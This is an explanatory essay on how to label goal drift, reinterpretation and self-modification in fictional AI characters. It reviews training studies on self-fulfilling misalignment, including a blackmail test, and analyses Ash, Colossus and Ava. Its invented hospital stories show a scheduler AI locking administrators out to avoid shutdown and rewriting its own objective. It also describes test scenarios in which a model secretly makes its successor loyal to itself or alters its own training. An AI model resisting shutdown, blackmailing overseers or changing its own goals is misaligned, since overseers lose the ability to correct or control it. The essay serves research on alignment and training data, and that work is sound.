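# Coding goal drift, value corruption and self-modification in fictional AI characters

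## What a label for a changing AI character has to record

Stories about artificial intelligence often centre on a change in the AI. An AI that ran a ship faithfully for years starts acting against the people aboard, or one built as a weapon comes to care about somebody. Researchers who study such stories, or who sort training text for language models, sometimes label them, for instance as depicting a misaligned AI (roughly, one that pursues something other than what it should). This kind of label is awkward when the AI changes, because it may fit only part of the story, and because the same ending can follow from quite different changes or from no change at all.

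Three invented stories show the difficulty. In each, a hospital uses an AI to schedule its operating theatres, the board decides to replace it, and on the last night the AI locks the administrators out of the console so that nobody can shut it down. In *First Day*, the AI cared about keeping itself running all along. The reader learns late in the story that it copied the administrators' passwords in its first week, in case someone ever tried to remove it. In *The Rewrite*, the AI starts out wanting shorter waiting lists. After losing repeated arguments with the surgeons, it decides that a scheduler bent on keeping control would get more done, and edits its own objective accordingly. In *Standing Orders*, nobody edits the AI. Its instructions contain the line "let no patient go untreated for want of a theatre", which for most of the book it takes to mean finding slots for people. Near the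 end, it reasons that without a scheduler there will be no slots, and it reads the same line as an order to stay switched on.

The three stories need different labels. The AI in *First Day* was at odds with the hospital from the start, the one in *The Rewrite* gave itself a new goal, and the one in *Standing Orders* kept its instruction but changed how it interpreted it. A coder (the person who assigns the labels) who looks only at the last act will miss these differences and give all three stories the same label.

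People use such labels because language models learn from large text collections that include fiction, and some researchers think models take on the behaviour described there. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Anthropic's model Claude most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* to test the general idea. The idea remains contested. Alexander Turner, who had warned about the effect as TurnTrout (2025) in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

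### Goals and the ways they change

A goal here is what a story shows a character pursuing for its own sake, as distinct from the steps it takes to get there. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses "final goals" in much the same way, to mean an agent's ultimate objectives. But *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that people often think of goals as strategies for pursuing some value, so anyone borrowing a definition from the technical literature should check which sense it uses. Locking the console is a step in all three hospital stories. Staying switched on is a goal in *First Day* but only a step in *Standing Orders*, where the AI would presumably accept shutdown if its replacement could fill the theatres just as well.

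An agent can come to treat a step toward its goal as a goal in itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation partly to detect this. In one version, they told a language model that its goal was to cut the emissions of the companies in a fund's portfolio, but that it should first make money until the fund reached a set size. Then they watched whether it went back to cutting emissions. An agent that keeps chasing profit after the fund reaches that size may have adopted the means as a permanent end, which they call intrinsification. A coder can similarly check whether an AI in a novel drops a step once it has served its purpose. Arike and colleagues judge by what the agent buys and sells, and make no claim about its internal states, but a coder with a reliable narrator can also use what the narrator reports about a character's wants.

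Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and a stated standard, such as its designers' intentions or the interests of the people it affects. The AI in *Standing Orders* is arguably doing as it was told, if judged by the letter of its instructions. It is misaligned with the board's intentions, since nobody who wrote that line wanted a scheduler that they could never remove. Whether it is misaligned with the patients' interests depends on whether the replacement is any good, which the story may never reveal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six candidate answers to the question "alignment with what?": instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. It takes the list from Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. These standards can differ even for one person: Gabriel separates the preferences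 that someone's behaviour shows from what they would want if they were rational and informed. The label "misaligned" is therefore incomplete unless the coder names the standard.

Initial misalignment is misalignment already present when the story's AI begins to operate, whether or not anyone has noticed it. *First Day* is an example, because the reader learns more about the AI but the AI itself does not change.

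Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals over time that nobody, including the AI, intended. Experimental papers define it slightly differently, by comparing the agent with its assignment. Arike and colleagues define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) defines it as behaviour that diverges from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. This comparison works well enough in experiments, where researchers give the agent its goal, but in fiction an AI's goal can differ from its assignment from the start. The AI in *First Day* departs from its assignment as soon as it copies the passwords, but it has not drifted, because its goals never change.

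Coders can borrow the idea of a baseline from these experiments. Arike and colleagues first ran each agent with no pressure on it and recorded what share of its budget went into stocks that fitted its goal. They then ran it again while emails and news articles pushed a rival goal, and subtracted the second share from the first. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score is 0.2. A claim that a character has changed also needs two observations, and a coder who starts from the famous scene has only the later one. Sometimes it is unclear where the earlier one should come from. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that recent agents held to their goal well under pressure, but often inherited the drift when the experimenters gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Similarly, if an AI in a novel inherits its predecessor's memories, the coder has to decide whether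 to take the baseline from the AI's own early behaviour or from its predecessor's.

Drift is not necessarily for the worse. When Arike and colleagues told agents to maximise profit and pressed them to lower emissions, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under a plain prompt. With the two goals swapped, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The models moved further from profit than from cutting emissions, and a shareholder and a climate campaigner would judge that movement differently.

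Value corruption is a change for the worse in an AI's goals or constraints caused by damage, decay or outside tampering. A hospital AI undergoes value corruption if its failing memory loses the rule against locking people out, or if a rival vendor secretly installs a hostile patch. Self-modification is an AI deliberately changing its own program, constraints or body, as in *The Rewrite*. It includes changes that don't affect the AI's goals, such as adding memory to schedule faster.

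Reinterpretation means that an instruction's wording stays the same while the AI changes what it takes the instruction to require. It is the hardest of these terms to place. One reader can say that the AI in *Standing Orders* keeps its goal (obey the instruction) but reads the instruction differently, while another can say that it adopts a new goal (stay on) under the same instruction. The choice depends on whether the story shows the AI caring about the instruction itself, which is unclear in some stories. It is safer to record the wording and the AI's reading of it separately.

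Growth, finally, is a change in goals or values that is an improvement by a stated standard. Like misalignment, it is a judgment about where the AI ends up. Drift, self-modification and reinterpretation describe how it got there, and value corruption covers both the process and the judgment. The terms overlap, since an AI can grow by rewriting itself or drift into something its makers would have wanted. A coder who must pick one term for such an AI leaves out either how it changed or how the result is judged.

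A character's behavior can also change while its goals stay the same. Suppose the hospital AI always wanted to remain in charge but had no access to the console until a software update in chapter nine. In that case, its capabilities changed. Or suppose it wants only to protect patients, and a forged memo convinces it that the shutdown will come in the middle of an operation. Then its beliefs changed, and exposing the forgery would end the lockout. If nobody proposed a shutdown before the last chapter, the AI had no earlier occasion to resist one, and its circumstances changed.

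A label should record an AI's capability separately from its goals, because stories about AIs that turn hostile as they get cleverer can lead readers to confuse the two. Bostrom (2012) gives the main reason for separating them in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The thesis is about possible minds, so it doesn't settle whether getting cleverer changed an AI's goals in a given story. But it does mean that a scene in which an AI gets cleverer is not, by itself, evidence that its goals have changed.

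### Codebooks, units and framing

Social scientists have labelled texts in this way for decades and call the method content analysis. *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) quotes a textbook definition that begins "the systematic and replicable examination of symbols of communication". Two or more people, called coders, label the same material separately and then compare results. They need a codebook of written definitions and rules for choosing labels. Disagreement between coders is informative because, according to Lacy and colleagues, the comparison is mainly meant to test the rules rather than the people.

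*The Platformized Commercial Persona*, a study of chief executives in short online videos, is a typical example of the procedure. The researchers wrote a codebook with a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and examples for each category. They tested it on 74 videos to clarify ambiguous distinctions, such as work footage versus business updates. Two coders then labelled all 372 videos independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third researcher settled those that remained. A codebook can also be developed from the material. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, a study of the difficulties Western Buddhists have with meditation, coders first gave passages in interview transcripts tentative headings and only later settled on the categories, each with a definition, criteria and a sample excerpt.

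Labels for AI characters will depend heavily on their exclusion criteria. An entry for self-modification, for example, might include any scene in which the AI edits its own program on purpose and exclude scenes in which a technician edits it.

The unit of coding is the stretch of text that receives one label, such as a scene, a document, a work or a series. The choice of unit made little difference in the study of executives, where it was one video, but it can change the label a character in a novel receives. If the unit is the scene, the three lockouts at the hospital rightly get the same label, since the same thing happens in each. A change of goals, however, is a difference between two scenes, so the unit has to be long enough to include both. A web page in a training collection may contain only the last chapter or a fan's two-line summary, which leaves the coder no early scene for comparison.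 A series can include too much, because a sequel can supply a motive that the first book left out.

Framing is the narration's judgement of a character's change, which the coder records separately from their own. Suppose *Standing Orders* ends with patients applauding in the corridor and a narrator who clearly approves. A coder can record that approval and still label the AI misaligned when judged against the board's intentions. Framing is close to what content analysts call valence, which is whether a text favours or opposes its subject. Lacy and colleagues consider valence harder to code than topic because it depends more on connotation, but they refuse to lower the required level of agreement for that reason.

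A label has to record more than the story's framing of the AI, although relying on framing alone is tempting. One stage of the filter that Tice and colleagues applied to their training text looked for intelligent non-human entities mentioned with negative sentiment, with HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example. Used alone, a rule like this would sort by tone, catching a gentle AI whom the narrator detests and missing a coup that the narrator applauds.

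### Six questions for every case

The six questions in the table are a proposal, and come from no published codebook. The answers are those for the hospital stories.

| Question | *First Day* | *The Rewrite* | *Standing Orders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What were the goals at the outset? | To keep itself running | To shorten waiting lists | To follow the line about untreated patients |
| 2. What are they at the end? | The same | To keep control of the schedule | To follow the same line, now read as an order to stay on |
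| 3. What caused the difference? | There is none | The AI edited its own objective | The AI reread its instructions |
| 4. By whose standard is the result judged? | The board's intentions: misaligned throughout | The board's intentions: misaligned after the edit | The board's intentions: misaligned after the rereading. The letter of the instruction: arguably not |
| 5. How does the narration judge it? | With horror | With regret | With approval |
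| 6. Which passages support each answer? | The late disclosure about the passwords | The quarrels with the surgeons; the night of the edit | The line as the AI explains it early on, and again near the end |

"Outset" in the first question means when the AI begins to operate, which may not be where the book begins. The evidence about the opening week in *First Day* comes near the end of the novel, so a coder who answered the first question after chapter one and never returned to it would get the story wrong.

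The third question needs "not shown" among its possible answers, because many plots could jump from a helpful AI to a locked console with nothing in between. Goal drift requires that nobody set out to bring the change about, so a story that doesn't show the cause gives no basis for coding the change as drift. The fourth question can have several answers, one for each standard the coder names.

As for the sixth, *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims* distinguishes manifest content, which a coder can tally objectively, such as the number of times a word appears, from latent content, which takes interpretation. For latent content, it follows the advice to use independent coders or to supply detailed excerpts. The AI's act of locking the console is close to manifest, but its motive is latent, and most of the disputes will be about motive. Coders who have cited their passages can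 at least find out why they disagree. If they relied on different passages, one of them should go back to the book. If they read the same passage differently, the codebook probably needs a clearer rule.

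## How existing studies label stories about AI, and what training on them does

Film scholars and machine-learning researchers already sort stories about AI into categories. Coders studying how AI characters change can borrow from this work, but it has no category for the change itself.

### What film researchers record

*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises featuring social robots, which are robots that interact with people. It examined the main tropes, the kinds of relationship between humans and robots, and how the robots' abilities compared with those of real machines. Films tended to stress either a robot's extreme social abilities or, slightly less often, its violent motives, so the relationships tended towards friendship or antagonism.

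The abstract of *Robots in movies* does not include change over a story among the three things it lists, though the full codebook may cover it. Change would be hard to record anyway, because some of the 34 entries are whole franchises, and a franchise can portray what looks like one character in opposite ways. In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine hunts Sarah Connor, and in the 1991 sequel, a machine of the same model protects her son. A coder who gives the franchise a single relationship has to pick one of these, and recording both would still not show that they involve two different machines.

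A smaller study, Yolcu's *Sinemada Yapay Zekâ Karakterlerinin Temsili* (2026; "The representation of AI characters in cinema"), looks more closely at the characters in *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. The coding scheme covers what kind of being the AI is (a tool, an agent or something like a person), its autonomy and who controls it, how humans and machines relate, and which ethical dilemmas the film raises. Yolcu reports that portrayals changed between periods, from a focus on threat and control towards more emotional and ambiguous characters, but gives each AI a single description for the whole film. For example, a summary table lists Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, as an emotional partner, which fits the middle of the film better than the end, when she leaves her human partner. Of Yolcu's categories, autonomy would be the easiest to adapt for tracking change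 within a film, since a coder could score it near the start and again near the end, but an AI can gain autonomy without its goals changing.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, studied a larger sample of 113 films and used software for the initial sorting. They recorded eleven facts about each film, all catalogue or box-office data, such as the director's gender, the distributor, the genre and the budget. Their information about the AI characters came only from 565 pages of plot synopses from the Internet Movie Database. A program called Alceste reduced the words to their root forms, divided the text into short segments and grouped the segments that shared vocabulary. It classified 73 per cent of the text into six groups. The researchers then named each group based on its typical words.

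The largest group, which Peiro and colleagues named "antagonist", holds 27 per cent of the classified text. Its typical words include "grab", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck". It consists mainly of the Terminator films, the animated film *9* and *RoboCop* (1987), although the cyborg policeman in *RoboCop* is the hero. The program had detected the vocabulary of gunfights, which is much the same whichever side the machine is on. *Blade Runner* appears in two groups, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* is in a group named "institution", alongside films about defence computers.

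This method could be adapted to look for change. A synopsis tells the plot more or less in order, so a researcher could compare the words around an AI in the first third with those in the last third to find candidates for a human coder to read. The comparison couldn't distinguish a change from a reveal, in which the audience learns something new about an AI that hasn't changed, because the words are likely to become more negative in both cases.

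Isabella Hermann, who writes about AI in science fiction, objects on more basic grounds to reading these films as portrayals of technology. She argues that AI in the genre is often a metaphor for human concerns, and that writers make their machines humanlike to make the drama work. Peiro and colleagues read *The Matrix* this way, comparing its simulated world to a bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber described it. On that reading, the film is about people who live under rules they never chose, and it uses its machines to show those rules.

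If Hermann is right, a count of misaligned AIs in fiction is weak evidence of what writers expect real AI to do. It is still sensible to label what happens in the story and record any metaphorical reading in a separate field, because two coders are more likely to agree that the machines in *The Matrix* farm human beings for energy than to agree on what the machines symbolise. Keeping the two apart matters particularly for growth. A robot that wins its freedom may stand for a person who does, and a reader who has the person in mind will probably approve of a rebellion that the robot's designers would call misaligned. Naming the standard, as the fourth of the six questions requires, at least makes that disagreement visible.

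Hermann's objection has less force when the purpose is training, because a language model receives the words of a story without a note on what the author meant. The training studies described below do not test whether a model learns something different from stories in which the machine is a metaphor than from stories in which it is meant literally.

### A keyword filter and a story of growth

Tice and colleagues made the most detailed published attempt to remove stories about bad AIs from training text. Their filter uses terms that they collected by hand and sorted into nine categories. Some terms flag a document on their own, while the rest flag it only if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity and a word from one of the negative categories.

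| Category | Number of terms | Examples | How it flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | On sight |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | On sight |
| AI companies and laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | On sight |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | On sight |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot | With a term from a category below |
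| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | With an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | With an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | With an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | extinction | With an entity |

To check the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents themselves. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, a few were positive, and 230 counted as misalignment discourse, which also included documents about other non-human intelligences in conflict with people. They wanted the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30 per cent of the data for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model reads general web text) and 7.88 per cent of the data for midtraining (a shorter second stage with higher-quality text). They replaced the flagged documents by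 repeating ones that had passed.

The filter would discard almost any plot summary of *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, the 1991 sequel, even though its main machine character grows by most standards. Human rebels have reprogrammed this killing machine to protect a boy. It learns from him why people value life, and in the end it asks to be destroyed so that nobody can misuse its parts. But almost any summary will name Skynet, the enemy AI that sends another machine to kill the boy. Skynet is on the list, and the filter discards any document that contains a listed name, regardless of what else happens in the story. It would also discard a story about a gentle hospital scheduler whose nurses jokingly call it HAL 9000.

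A growth story that names no famous villain can also be removed. The negative nouns include "goals" and "consciousness", which are hard to avoid when describing a change in an AI character. A document is removed if it mentions a robot in one paragraph and goals in another, so an essay praising a robot for giving up its old goals would be removed along with one about a robot that kills its crew.

The hand labels have the same limit, because they also apply to whole documents. A story in which an AI deceives people at first and protects them by the end has to be labeled as either misalignment discourse or positive discourse, and a filter designed to catch all misalignment discourse will presumably catch it.

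The broad filter suited Tice and colleagues' purpose. They wanted a collection with almost no discussion of AI so that they could measure the effect of such discussion. They knowingly accepted many false positives, and they say that a rule-based filter like theirs is probably unsuitable for production training. One document the list caught is a podcast transcript with a long plug for a free course on professional networking, followed by a remark about "genocidal conflict" between humans and another intelligent species. But the filter limits what their results show about stories, because it removed AI villains, reformed villains and loyal robots together from the training data, along with a good deal of ordinary technology news.

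### What the documents did to the models

The worry behind the filter is self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model becomes less aligned because its training text describes AIs as misaligned. To test whether this happens, Tice and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on the filtered version. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about one per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. The documents imitate research papers, news reports and textbook chapters, as well as science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

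The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. In others, the model itself could change. The aligned answer is to accept training that would remove its misaligned goals, but to leave its training alone when it finds a way to alter it and become more autonomous. The aligned answer therefore depends mostly on whether the developers approve of the change, not on whether the model stays the same. Developer approval is one of several standards that a coder might name.

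The invented documents covered the same scenarios as 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and other writing about AI safety. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no training documents for them, so results on these show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents. The table's last column gives results after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

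| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents in a final extra stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

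All figures are shares of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed much besides stories, so the result doesn't show that stories do the harm, let alone one kind of story. The filtered model may also have learned little about how an AI behaves. On a separate personality test, its answers stayed closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on some unpleasant traits. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

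The added misaligned documents are a more direct test, and the result depends on when in training they appeared. Documents spread through the whole of training raised the rate on the article questions by six points and had no effect on the textbook questions. When the researchers added them only near the end, the rate on the textbook questions rose from 40 per cent to between 60 and 68 per cent. The effect of late exposure evidently generalised beyond the situations the documents describe, at least to other multiple-choice questions of the same type.

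After post-training, the model that had read misaligned documents throughout surprisingly ended up below the ordinary model, at 21 per cent against 34. The two models that had read them late stayed above the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they can't say how much the numbers would change if they repeated the whole experiment.

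Aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples does more than removing bad ones. In many of the good examples, an AI considers a misaligned action and then decides against it. These are the closest the documents come to showing a change of character, but they are not very close, because an AI that considers lying and then tells the truth may have had the same goals throughout.

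In an appendix experiment, Tice and colleagues started from filtered text and tried two collections of stories in place of the short scenario documents. For the first, they rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second contained about 29,000 stories about an invented entity whose conduct followed a list of good character traits. Both did substantially worse than the scenario documents. The researchers suggest that novels spend most of their words on scenery and other people, that the stories mostly involved situations unlike the high-stakes ones in the test, and that small models may not generalise well from one to the other. The scenario documents also had the advantage of resembling the test questions. The AI companion was supposed to be good from beginning to end, so the poor results of these stories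 don't show whether an AI that becomes good would have worked better.

### Larger models, with conflicting results

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same invented documents on a larger model under more realistic conditions. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden or magnified the effect of the documents.

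On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the first study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The researchers also used tests that looked less like the documents. In chat conversations, the model trained on misaligned AIs behaved about as well as the one trained on aligned AIs on all but two tests, and it behaved better on one of those two, which tested concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks and may cheat or break rules in secret, the three models didn't differ significantly on average.

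In the chat results, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the one trained on none, and clearly better on two tests. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. If so, it would matter that a story deals with what an AI ought to do, but whether its AI is good or bad would matter less than most people assume, and whether a bad AI was always bad or turned bad would presumably matter less still. The researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. They also note that 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) may have been too little text, and that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

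By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used training to reduce blackmail, a failure seen in an earlier Claude model. In their test scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers measured how often the AI tried to blackmail him. They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories in which AIs follow the constitution. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user.

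The 19 per cent figure comes from training on the mixture, so it doesn't measure the effect of stories alone. Other experiments in the same post come closer to measuring that. An early one trained only on 14 million tokens of stories and significantly lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour. In a later one, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents further reduced blackmail and similar behaviour, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Some of that reduction may come from the extra text, because larger collections generally worked better. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

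It is unclear why one company found a lasting benefit and the other didn't, because both the documents and the later training differed. OpenAI used short scenarios that an outside group had written to match a set of test questions, while Anthropic's stories narrated an AI's inner life, including how it handled self-criticism and stayed calm under pressure. OpenAI left safety data out of the later training, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. The results on blackmail conflict less than the headlines suggest, because it was one of the two tests on which OpenAI's models clearly benefited from training on documents, and on which aligned documents led to better results than misaligned ones.

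OpenAI's design was stronger in one respect, because it included a model trained on text about bad AIs. Kutasov and colleagues report no such comparison for their stories. Their models improved after training on stories about good AIs, but without that control, their results don't rule out that stories about bad AIs, told with the same attention to motives, would have helped as well. The researchers believe that stories about psychological health matter, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

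There is some evidence about which features of a text matter, though it comes from chat transcripts. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When more of the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. If fiction works similarly, it would be worth recording the reasons a story gives for an AI's conduct, and for any change in it, as well as the conduct itself.

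### The missing comparison

None of the three training studies compared stories about AIs that change with stories about AIs that stay the same. Tice and colleagues sorted their documents by the action the AI takes, and OpenAI's researchers adopted the same division. For its first set of stories, Anthropic asked for an AI that embodies the constitution, which leaves little room for one that has to learn to embody it. For a later set of documents, Anthropic also prohibited examples of Claude or any other real model behaving badly, because the model being trained might take them as a description of itself. A story in which Claude starts out deceitful and reforms would break that rule. Some of Anthropic's stories may well contain an AI that learns something, but nobody separated them from the rest.

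So it is untested whether labelling change in AI characters is useful for training. The finding that late documents have larger effects than early ones concerns the order in which a model reads documents, not the order of events within a story.

To test whether a model learns mainly from how often fictional AIs behave well or from how they change over a story, researchers could write four sets of stories with the same AI, setting and length. The AI would behave well throughout the first set, behave badly throughout the second, start badly and improve in the third, and start well and go wrong in the fourth. The third and fourth sets would contain the same amount of bad behaviour. Researchers could then train a separate copy of a model on each set and test it on situations unlike those in the stories. If frequency matters most, the copies trained on the third and fourth sets should behave similarly,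 somewhere between the other two. If the direction of change matters, the copy trained on improvement should behave better than the one trained on decline. The researchers would also need a version of the third set in which the early bad behaviour turns out to have been a misunderstanding, to tell whether the model had learned from the AI's growth or just from a happy ending.

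## Goals present from the start in Alien, Colossus and Ex Machina

An AI character can seem to turn on the people around it even though its goals have not changed. Three possible examples are Ash, the science officer in the film *Alien* (1979); Colossus, the defence computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* and the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*; and Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina* (2014). Each of them kills people or tries to, so a coder who compared their first and last scenes would be inclined to record a change of goals. That would almost certainly be a mistake for Ash, but the other two cases are less clear.

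### The reveal and a test for change

A reveal changes only what the audience knows, but coders mistake it for a change in the character because the character's behavior tends to change at the same moment. In *Alien*, Ripley, one of the ship's officers, finds a secret order on its computer, and Ash, until then a quiet colleague, tries to kill her almost at once. A character with a secret goal behaves well for as long as that helps keep the goal secret, and discovery removes this reason for behaving well. Ash's sudden violence is therefore good evidence that his circumstances have changed, but not that his goals have.

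In the same-situation test, the coder judges whether the AI as first depicted would have acted the same way in the later situation. The coder picks the act that looks like a turn, notes what the AI knows and can do by then, and imagines the early AI with the same knowledge and abilities, facing the same people and the same threat. If the early AI would have done the same thing, its goals probably haven't changed, and its circumstances, beliefs or capabilities explain the act. Otherwise, its goals probably have changed. A researcher could give a simulated character the same scenario at several stages, but someone coding a finished film has to argue from the existing scenes.

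The phrase "as first depicted", like "outset" in the first of the six questions, includes anything the work later reveals about the AI's early days. Otherwise, the coder would record a change in every story that initially hides the AI's goals.

Using later disclosures is also risky because once people know that a character was hiding something, they can reinterpret almost any act of kindness as a cover. A sensible precaution is to look for at least one early act that would be hard to explain if the character had nothing to hide.

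### Ash

*Alien* has several such acts. At first, Ash is scrupulous about company rules. When the cargo ship *Nostromo* picks up a signal from a nearby planet, he reminds the crew that they will forfeit their shares if they don't investigate. Then Kane, one of the search party, comes back with an alien creature attached to him, and Ash breaks quarantine and disobeys Ripley to let him aboard. This looks like compassion on a first viewing, but Ash also talks Ripley out of going after the search party to warn them, ignores a crewmate who keeps urging him to freeze Kane, and tells everyone not to touch the young alien when it bursts out of Kane's chest.

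In *Alien*, Ash enforces the rule that brings the crew to the organism but breaks the one that would keep it off the ship. A secret order explains both actions. As worded in Alien Anthology Wiki's *Special Order 937*, the order makes returning the organism the first priority and ends with "Crew expendable". The study guide Shmoop describes it as a hidden objective for the science officer only.

The film reveals Ash's goal when Ripley finds the order. The same-situation test is whether, on the day of the landing, Ash would have attacked someone who was about to prevent the delivery. He very probably would have, since he was already risking everyone's life for it. He was aligned with the company's intentions and misaligned with the crew's interests from the start of the film.

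Ash may still change in a smaller way. When the crew reconnect his severed head to question him, he says he admires the alien, which he considers free of conscience and remorse. The film scholar Kristin Thompson points out that his orders didn't explicitly tell him to kill anyone. She suggests that when he tries to kill Ripley by forcing a rolled-up magazine down her throat, he is imitating the creature's attack on Kane. If so, he may have come to value the alien for its own sake during the voyage. This would add to his original goal, but it can't explain why he broke quarantine, because he did that before he could study the creature.

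A coder who treats the whole franchise as the unit will find a larger change in Ash. In Tim Lebbon's 2014 novel *Alien: Out of the Shadows*, Ash's program survives in Ripley's escape shuttle for 37 years, apparently goes insane, and imagines an intimate connection with her. This change belongs in a label for the novel or the series, but not in one for the 1979 film.

### Colossus

Colossus is much more open about its goals. The American government gives it irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, expecting an unemotional machine to make the world safer. Soon after activation, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, called Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The two machines start by exchanging elementary mathematics and soon reach a level nobody can follow. When the leaders cut the link, each machine fires a nuclear missile at the other's country, and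 the leaders restore it. By the end, Colossus controls the world. In its final broadcast, it claims to have prevented war, as its makers intended, and detonates two missiles to punish secret attempts to disarm it.

The activation scene shows Colossus's goal at the outset, and its makers already know it. During the missile exchange, they discover how far Colossus will go to achieve it.

Whether Colossus kept its goal depends partly on how the coder words it. If the goal was to prevent war, then ruling the world serves it. If the goal was to defend the United States, then Colossus has abandoned it by the time it starts killing Americans. The missile exchange is some evidence against the second wording. In the novel, both machines refuse to shoot down the missiles until their link is restored, so Colossus is willing to let one hit Texas. A machine that put the country's defence first would be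 unlikely to do this, unless it thought the link mattered more to the country than Texas did.

To apply the same-situation test, a coder asks whether a newly activated Colossus, with control of both arsenals, would have made the same threats. It probably would have, because it used its missiles to overrule its makers the first time they seriously obstructed it. But before it was linked to Guardian, Colossus only gave a warning and made a request. It fired its first missile after an exchange with Guardian that no human could interpret, and in the film it later announces that the two machines have merged. A coder could argue that it acquired a new goal from Guardian or modified itself, and nothing in the plot rules this out. The simpler explanation is that it kept its goal and gained the means to pursue it. A coder can reasonably prefer that explanation, but should record it with less confidence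 than the answer for Ash.

### Ava

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, has built a robot named Ava and keeps her confined. He brings in Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether she is conscious. Ava shows a romantic interest in Caleb, who secretly changes the security system so that a power cut will open the doors. She escapes, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the building.

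Ava hides her aim from Caleb, and Alex Garland, the film's writer and director, largely hides it from the audience too. The best early evidence of it is the power cuts. In Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, an unofficial transcript, a cut locks Caleb in his room on his first night, and Nathan remarks that they have been having them "recently". In her fourth session with Caleb, Ava admits she causes the cuts by overloading the system from her charging plates. She says she does it so the two of them can see how they behave when nobody is watching. But that can't explain the cuts before Caleb arrived. If Ava caused those too, she may have been testing the building's defences.

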